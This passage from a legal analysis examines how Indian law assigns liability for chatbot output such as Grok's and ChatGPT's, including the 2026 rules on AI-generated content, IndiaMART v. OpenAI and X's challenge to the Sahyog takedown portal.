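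Musk put the responsibility on users. The Free Press Journal reported that he warned them against creating illegal content with Grok. His position was that they would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. In the IT Act's terms, this makes the user the originator and Grok a tool. The comparison with uploading is strained, because an uploader already has the picture, whereas xAI's model generates it from the user's request. Supreme Court Observer similarly notes that the output depends on training data, internal settings and filters that users do not control.

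The ministry extended its deadline by two days, and X replied on 7 January. Sinha writes that the reply described X's policies on removing content at length, but the government found too little in it about what X had removed and how it would prevent a recurrence. X later deleted images and accounts. The often repeated statement that X "accepted its mistake" is the government's description of X's position, given by officials to the Deccan Herald. Even if it is accurate, a company can admit to poor moderation without conceding that a chatbot's output is the company's own speech.

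The ministry accused X of failing in due diligence, which is an intermediary's duty, so it was treating X as a carrier that had broken the conditions of its immunity. Deshpande and Anam (2026), both of the Internet Freedom Foundation, criticise this approach in *Analyzing Regulatory Gaps Revealed by India's Response to the Grok Debacle*. They warn that a chatbot outside any social network could do the same harm and fall into a "regulatory grey zone". They trace the approach to the government's AI governance guidelines of November 2025, according to which "a separate law to regulate AI is not needed" at the current level of risk.

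Avoiding court may also have suited the ministry. Supreme Court Observer points out that a judgment on Grok would have set a precedent for other generative AI tools. Corresponding with X instead left the ministry free to decide later how to act.

### The February 2026 rules

On 10 February 2026, the ministry amended the IT Rules, effective 20 February. Intermediaries must now take reasonable technical measures to stop users from creating or spreading unlawful AI-generated content. They must also label lawful AI-generated content and attach traceable metadata to it. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports the government's position that companies lose their safe harbour if they do not comply with the IT Rules.

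These new duties would not have covered the March 2025 replies. They apply to "synthetically generated information", which the amendment defines as audio, visual or audio-visual material that appears real and depicts a person or an event. This definition excludes typed insults and political opinions. It fits the government's stated reasons for the amendment, which included deepfakes and misinformation, according to SFLC.in's *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules*. Text remains subject to the older due diligence rules, including Rule 3(1)(b), which the government had invoked against Gemini.

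The amendment bears indirectly on text. Its duties are based on the assumption that a service on which people generate content can be an intermediary, and that the users create that content. This is close to Musk's view of who is responsible. Three months later, a judge in Calcutta leaned toward the opposite view.

### *IndiaMART v. OpenAI*

IndiaMART, an online marketplace for businesses, sued OpenAI in December 2025 because ChatGPT was leaving out links to its website. OpenAI said it withheld them because the United States Trade Representative had put IndiaMART on a list of "notorious markets" associated with intellectual property violations. IndiaMART objected that ChatGPT still linked to other sites on the list, such as Taobao. It argued that ChatGPT was an intermediary and so had a duty under the IT Rules not to discriminate. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT was an originator.

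On 20 May 2026, Justice Ravi Krishan Kapur refused to order OpenAI to show the links while the case continued, and provisionally agreed that ChatGPT was closer to an originator. The judge reasoned that a search engine finds and ranks existing pages, while a language model composes a new response. JSA's *ChatGPT is not an Intermediary says Calcutta High Court* (2026) quotes the judge as calling ChatGPT "an active participant rather than a mere intermediary".

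Mohapatra's account of the ruling in *Generative AI* is confusing about the user's role. Mohapatra first writes that the user would be the originator and ChatGPT the provider of a resource, and then that the court classified language models as originators. Sourav's summary, *ChatGPT Is 'Originator', Not 'Intermediary' Under IT Act*, is clearer. The judge considered the argument that ChatGPT generates nothing without a prompt, so the user supplies the intent and the platform only executes it. The judge was not persuaded, at least at this stage, that this made ChatGPT an intermediary. This leaves open the possibility that a user is an originator too.

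The reasoning applies easily to Grok, which also composes its answers. The judge rejected IndiaMART's disparagement claim partly because OpenAI had not published anything. Grok's replies on X were public, so a complainant against Grok would have an advantage over IndiaMART on that point.

But the ruling is weaker authority than the headlines about it suggest. The judge left the final classification to the trial, after technical and expert evidence, and JSA describes the order as only an early signal. IndiaMART would have lost anyway, because the judge found that OpenAI had breached no duty to it even if ChatGPT was an intermediary. OpenAI also gained by disclaiming intermediary status, because this freed it from the alleged duty not to discriminate. A company sued for defamation over a chatbot's answer would want that status for the immunity it brings, but no one in the IndiaMART case had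 a reason to argue for that immunity.

The judge observed that Parliament had written the IT Act for a world in which only people and legal entities could originate messages. The judge called for a law that would divide liability between developers and users according to their control over the system and participation in it. Under such a law, a user who dictates an insult to Grok could bear more liability than a user who asks it who is honest.

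Two months later, the government was asked in the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, whether chatbots are intermediaries and whether it would distinguish systems that help people find other people's content from systems that generate their own. Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, answered in writing on 29 July that this "depends upon the nature of the service provided", its functions, and the applicable law. The answer fits the Act, which applies its test record by record, but it gives little guidance to someone who wants to sue over a reply from Grok, because Grok both retrieves other people's posts and writes its own.

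### The proposal to withdraw safe harbour

In November 2026, newspapers reported that the ministry was considering removing social media platforms' immunity. Business Standard's *Govt weighs removing 'blanket protection' for social media platforms* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that a platform which uses algorithms to rank, promote or suppress posts "has an active role in deciding its fate". This extends the Delhi judges' idea of an active platform to nearly every social network. According to Free Press Journal's *Clash With Big Tech*, which summarises an Indian Express report, only internet providers, telecom operators and peer-to-peer messaging services would keep the immunity. The talks were at an early stage, and the change would probably require Parliament to amend the IT Act.

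The reported motives are partly political. According to Free Press Journal, some in the establishment were concerned that algorithms had amplified opposition narratives over official messaging, and Instagram had helped mobilise support for student protests in July. Facebook also briefly withheld a video by Modi that month. In August, a parliamentary committee warned that Meta, Facebook's owner, could lose its safe harbour unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta warned of 'safe harbour' protection loss over Modi reel row* (2026). Section 79 offers no obvious basis for this penalty, because it concerns liability for what a platform carries, and the complaint was that Facebook had taken the video down.

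The Indian Express also linked the proposal to a Supreme Court order of 15 October. The judges said losing safe harbour is too drastic for routine non-compliance but too weak a deterrent against persistent violations. They wanted fines and other proportionate penalties, with loss of immunity as a last resort, which is nearly the opposite of a blanket withdrawal.

The proposal might change little for Grok's own replies, because X may well have no immunity for them already. It would matter more for users' posts, since X could become liable for the prompts they write to provoke Grok and the screenshots they share of its answers. The legal position of chatbots that are not part of a social network would remain uncertain.

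SFLC.in (2026) issued a statement on the reports on 6 November, noting that the ministry was also discussing closer oversight of platforms. The group had already opposed draft rules of 30 March 2026 that, as quoted by ThePrint, would make compliance with the ministry's "clarifications, advisories, directions" part of due diligence. Under such a rule, a company that ignored an advisory like the one on AI models in 2024 could lose its immunity. Tech Observer summarises SFLC.in's main objection as "censorship by proxy", meaning that platforms would remove lawful posts in advance to keep their immunity. Platforms with no immunity would have a similar incentive, because they could be sued over a post as soon as it appeared. X would have little reason to defend a chatbot's opinion of the prime minister in court when it could stop the chatbot from giving one.

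## X's lawsuit over government takedown orders

X was already suing the Indian government when the row over Grok began. Its petition, *X Corp v. Union of India*, had its first hearing in the Karnataka High Court on 17 March 2025, two days before the first reports that the IT ministry had contacted X about Grok. The lawsuit is about official notices telling X to remove its users' posts. Justice M. Nagaprasanna eventually framed eleven questions to decide the case. SFLC.in goes through each of them, and none concerns a chatbot's replies.

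The lawsuit and the Grok controversy became linked mainly because of timing. Newslaundry's *X moves Karnataka HC over takedown orders through govt portal* (2025) covered the lawsuit on 20 March, while Grok was still in the news. Both also involved X's immunity under Section 79 of the IT Act. Officials were wondering whether X had any immunity for what Grok wrote, and X objected in its lawsuit to how officials threatened its immunity for what users post.

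### Two ways to remove a post

The government can use either Section 69A or Section 79, as Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) sets out. The Section 69A procedure is the slower one. An order must serve one of a few purposes: protecting India's sovereignty, defence, security, foreign relations or public order, or preventing incitement to a serious offence related to these. A Gujarat High Court order, *Vikas Vijay Nair versus State of Gujarat & Ors* (2026), records the steps:

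1. A ministry, state government or police force sends a request, with reasons, to a designated officer, usually in the IT ministry.
2. A committee of officials from several ministries and the government's cybersecurity agency examines it. Where feasible, the platform or the person who posted gets a hearing.
3. If the committee recommends blocking, the IT ministry's top civil servant must approve the order, and the reasons must be in writing.

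In an emergency, the top civil servant can approve blocking at once, and the committee reviews the decision within 48 hours. The rules require officials to keep requests confidential. A platform that disobeys an order commits a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

Under Section 79(3)(b), an authorised officer can decide that a post is unlawful and notify the platform without a committee or a hearing. These notices often go through Sahyog (Hindi for "cooperation"), a portal that the home ministry's cybercrime centre has run since October 2024. One notice the judge examined gave the link to the post and the law it had allegedly broken, and required X to remove the post within 36 hours. If X leaves such a post up, it loses safe harbour for that post and may have to defend it in court.

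After a crowd crush killed at least 18 people at New Delhi railway station in February 2025, for example, the railway ministry gave X 36 hours to remove more than 250 links to videos of it. The ministry said the footage was unethical and could cause disorder. Public order is a ground for blocking content under Section 69A, so the ministry could have taken its request to the committee. Instead, its own officials decided that footage of a disaster at a station run by the railways should be removed. In July, X's lawyer told the judge about another railway notice, over a video of a woman driving a car along railway tracks. X considered the video news.

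The government has since amended Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, which governs the notices and used to set no minimum rank for senders. Since 15 November 2025, the sender must be at least a joint secretary (a senior civil servant), or a director in bodies that have no joint secretary. A police sender must be a specially authorised officer of at least deputy inspector general rank. Notices must identify the legal basis and the exact link, and a more senior official must review them every month. This addresses the part of X's complaint about junior officers, but one official can still decide without hearing the user. The February 2026 rules then cut the time limit for complying from 36 hours to three, which leaves a platform little time to question a notice.

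Neither Section 69A nor Section 79(3)(b) fits Grok's March 2025 replies well. The insult to Toka and the answer about Gandhi fall under none of the Section 69A grounds, though an official might cite "public order" to block the answer about communal hatred. A Section 79(3)(b) notice could allege defamation, but by ignoring it X would risk only an immunity that it may not have for Grok's words. The lawsuit therefore matters more for users' own posts about Grok, which X would have to remove within hours of a notice.

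### What each side takes from *Shreya Singhal*

The legal argument centers on *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a law against "grossly offensive" online messages but upheld Section 69A because of its safeguards. The court also narrowed Section 79(3)(b), holding that platforms must remove posts only in response to a court order or government notification, and only for unlawful acts related to the grounds in Article 19(2). It reasoned that platforms could not reasonably judge millions of private complaints.

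X argued that "notification" here must mean a Section 69A order, because otherwise the government could skip the safeguards that had persuaded the Supreme Court to uphold blocking. X asked for declarations that Section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to order removals and that Rule 3(1)(d) and Sahyog are invalid. It also asked the court to protect its staff from coercion over its refusal to join Sahyog, according to The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal*. Digipub, an association of 92 digital news publishers, intervened in support of X. Digipub's lawyers included Apar Gupta, who had commented on Grok for DW.

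The government replied that *Shreya Singhal* dated from an earlier period of the internet, when India had about a quarter as many users as today, and that it had relied on a 1997 American ruling, *Reno v. ACLU*. It described Sahyog as an administrative procedure that served platforms' own interests, according to LiveLaw's *X Corp Can't Challenge Indian Laws Regulating Social Media* (2025). It also conceded that only Section 69A allows binding blocking orders. On this view, a notice only informs a platform that a post is unlawful, and the platform may refuse to remove it and risk losing in court.

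That distinction is hard to maintain in practice, because a company that hosts hundreds of millions of posts will rarely risk its immunity over one of them. In the Gujarat case, the state government argued that Section 79 was a rule about liability, not a blocking power, but also that it "forces compliance with takedown orders". Nagaprasanna likewise called the notices "orders in consonance with the law".

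The wording of *Shreya Singhal* helps the government more than X admits, because the judges mentioned government notifications alongside court orders and did not tie them to Section 69A. X has the stronger argument about purpose, because it would be odd for the Supreme Court to approve one procedure because of its safeguards and also accept another that has fewer safeguards and covers more kinds of speech.

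The government also had to show that its officers don't act arbitrarily. Solicitor General Tushar Mehta said they target only unlawful material, and his examples included "showing the Nation in a poor state". Article 19(2) doesn't list that as a ground for restricting speech, and the description would cover much ordinary journalism. It could also cover Grok's answer that India ranked 159th for press freedom.

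### The judgment of 24 September 2025

Nagaprasanna dismissed the petition in a 351-page judgment, calling Sahyog "an instrument of public good". Verdictum's *No Social Media Platform Can Treat Indian Marketplace As A Mere Playground* reports the judge's view that social media cannot be left in "a state of anarchic freedom".

The judge did not follow *Shreya Singhal*, reasoning that it dealt with the IT rules of 2011, which the government replaced in 2021. SFLC.in objects that Sections 69A and 79 of the IT Act and the blocking procedure have not changed since 2015. The objection is strong because the power in dispute comes from the Act, which the Supreme Court had already interpreted, and new rules cannot give officials more power than the Act does.

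X's free speech claim failed because Article 19 protects only citizens, as the same court had told it in 2023. X also relied on Article 14, which guarantees equality, forbids arbitrary official action, and protects foreigners too. The judge treated this as a disguised Article 19 claim. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) points out that foreign companies can invoke Article 14 and criticises the judge for not considering X's arguments on their merits. SFLC.in adds that Digipub's members, and many of the people whose posts officials want removed, are Indian citizens with a clear right to speak. The judgment did not address their claim, although they had raised it in the same case.

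The Leaflet's columnist accused the judge of "paying lip service to Article 19's limits". But the column overstates the safeguards in Section 69A by calling the review committee "a judicial committee". The committee consists of government officials. A Section 69A order must involve more officials and include written reasons, but no judge has to approve it.

There is a reasonable case for the ruling. Section 79(3)(b) mentions notice from "the appropriate Government or its agency". If that meant only Section 69A orders, the phrase would add little, since ignoring such an order is already a crime. The notice the judge examined also specified the link and the alleged offence. X's transparency report for August 2025 listed 31 pending grievances about child sexual exploitation and no action on any of them, which makes it harder to trust the company to police itself.

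The argument about speed is weaker. The judge thought that harm would be done before officials completed the "rigamarole of procedure" under Section 69A, but the emergency procedure exists for this situation. During the hearings, X deleted an account calling itself the "Supreme Court of Karnataka" within minutes after it was exposed in court. This showed that X can act fast, but the dispute is about who decides when X must act.

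One part of the judgment could count against X in a future case about Grok. X had argued that its platform runs without human involvement. The judge answered that people design and train algorithms, so a company cannot use them to escape the law. SFLC.in, which disliked most of the ruling, saw merit in this reasoning. The judge was discussing software that spreads users' posts, but the reasoning applies more directly to software like Grok that writes posts itself.

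### The appeal and the Supreme Court's stay

X announced on 29 September that it would appeal. In the post, quoted in *X to challenge K'taka HC ruling on Sahyog Portal* (Sharma, 2025), X said the portal let "millions of police officers" issue arbitrary orders. That looks like an exaggeration even under the old rule, because an officer needed authorisation to send a notice. *X Corp Moves Karnataka High Court In Appeal Against Ruling* (Plumber, 2025) dates the filing to 14 November, the day before the stricter rule on who could send notices took effect.

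X argues in its appeal that the judgment makes Section 69A pointless, since officials can now block the same post with or without the section's safeguards. X also warned that a future government could use this power against any criticism it disliked. On 10 March 2026, two appeal judges asked the government to respond and set the next hearing for 11 June, according to South First's *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp's petition* (2026).

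Meanwhile, the comedian Kunal Kamra and the lawyer Haresh Jagtiani had challenged Sahyog and the amended Rule 3(1)(d) in the Bombay High Court. As Indian citizens, they can rely on Article 19, which X cannot. In July, the court gave the government until the 29th to file its defence, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Bombay HC Seeks Centre's Reply on Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal* (2026). Before that deadline, the Supreme Court halted both cases, along with X's appeal and one by Digipub. Its order in *Union of India & Anr. versus Digipub News India Foundation & Ors* (2026) is dated 22 July, although The Wire (2026) dates the stay to 7 August, when the news came out.

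The government had asked the Supreme Court to take over all four cases. It argued that the High Courts had read *Shreya Singhal* in contradictory ways, because judges in Bombay had relied on it to strike down a government fact-checking unit. The Tech Trace's *Edition 34*, which reviewed the petition, says those judges ruled on a different clause, which covers what users may not post, while Rule 3(1)(d) covers how platforms must remove it. A single Supreme Court ruling would still be useful because the IT Rules apply nationwide.

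The stay pauses the challenges to Sahyog but not the notices, so delay favours the government. The Supreme Court asked for responses by 10 August, but no decision on the transfer is known. Free Press Journal's *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra's Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die* (2026) reports that the Bombay judges postponed their two cases indefinitely on 11 September. Hindustan Times' *Sahyog Portal could detect, remove child abuse material* (2026) reports that in October, in a matter about such material, the Supreme Court said it expected "much more" of Sahyog than the portal can currently do. The Supreme Court evidently sees a use for the portal, but that doesn't settle whether officials may use it against political posts.

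In the autumn, X received notices bearing the Delhi Police's name to remove or hide three accounts that document online censorship, including SFLC.in's. X forwarded copies to SFLC.in. By 8 November, neither the police nor the government had confirmed that the notices were genuine, and it was unclear whether X had complied, according to *Takedown requests on X against Indian accounts that document online censorship* (2026).

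*Blocked, never told why* (Surya, 2026) describes a film critic's satirical post about a political party, which X restricted within hours at the IT ministry's request. The government says most takedowns target fraud, child abuse material and offences against women and children. SFLC.in found that most of the material taken down after youth protests in 2026 was political. Both claims could be true, since they cover different periods and sets of posts.

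### X's compliance record

X says it received 29,118 removal requests from the Indian government between January and June 2025 and acted on 26,641, or 91.49%. It gave these figures in its appeal to rebut the judge's remark that X wanted to disobey Indian law.

In the Gujarat case about AI deepfakes, the home ministry complained that "respondent no. 7" had formally answered only 13 of 94 notices since 2024. The order does not name this company, but it is probably X. The five companies in the case are numbered 5 to 9, and Telangana Today's *Gujarat HC issues notices to Meta, X, Google over AI misuse PIL* (2026) lists X third. The company had still disabled 864 of the 1,160 links in those notices, about three-quarters, so it seems to have removed many posts without replying.

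In April 2026, the Gujarat High Court told all five companies to join Sahyog. X applied on 14 August to have that direction modified, according to LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026). The outcome is not publicly known.

X argues in court that an official may not decide alone that a post is unlawful, yet it acts on more than nine in ten government requests. X may still be sincere. It told the Karnataka court that it faced a "Catch-22", because obeying notices harms free speech and refusing them means losing safe harbour. Its total also includes Section 69A orders, which it must obey and accepts as a lawful procedure. Plumber's account does not separate these orders from notices, so it does not show how often X removed a post because one officer considered it unlawful. But X's objections in court do little for a user who loses a post, and the record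 gives no reason to expect X to resist if officials objected to a screenshot of Grok insulting a politician.

There is no public record of X arguing in an Indian court that safe harbour protects Grok's output. Plumber's account of the appeal does not mention Grok, and X answered the January 2026 notice about sexualised images by letter, not in court. The argument is most likely to come up in the Gujarat case, because the judges there have asked X to respond on the duties of platforms whose users generate content with AI.
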